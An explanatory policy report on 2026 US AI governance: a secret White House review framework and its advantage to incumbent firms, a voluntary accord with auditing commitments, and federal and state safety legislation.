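The White House finished the voluntary scheme on time, in early August, but declined to publish it. The Next Web reported that the tests and thresholds were classified and that the framework was unclassified but not public. Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the framework was expected to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property during the 30 days of government access.

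Keeping the review framework secret gives an advantage to companies that have seen it. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published, and that open-source developers had largely missed the chance to preview it. A small developer can't prepare for a test it knows nothing about, or judge whether its model is covered.

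In mid-October, when the framework was still secret, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it applies to and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. That is a reasonable inference from what happened to Anthropic in June, but it is hard to verify without knowing what happens to a developer that declines to take part.

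The June order lets the government and developers choose trusted partners together, but how they do so is the most important unknown for customers. The public doesn't know whether officials can veto a candidate, what evidence they use or whether a rejected company gets an explanation. The clearest remaining example of government approval for individual customers is Anthropic's highest cybersecurity tier, where federal officials help to vet every applicant.

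A second voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers the developers' own conduct. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The published commitments do not include customer approval.

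Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, testing before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These state laws impose duties on developers but don't give a customer whom the government rejects the right to know why.
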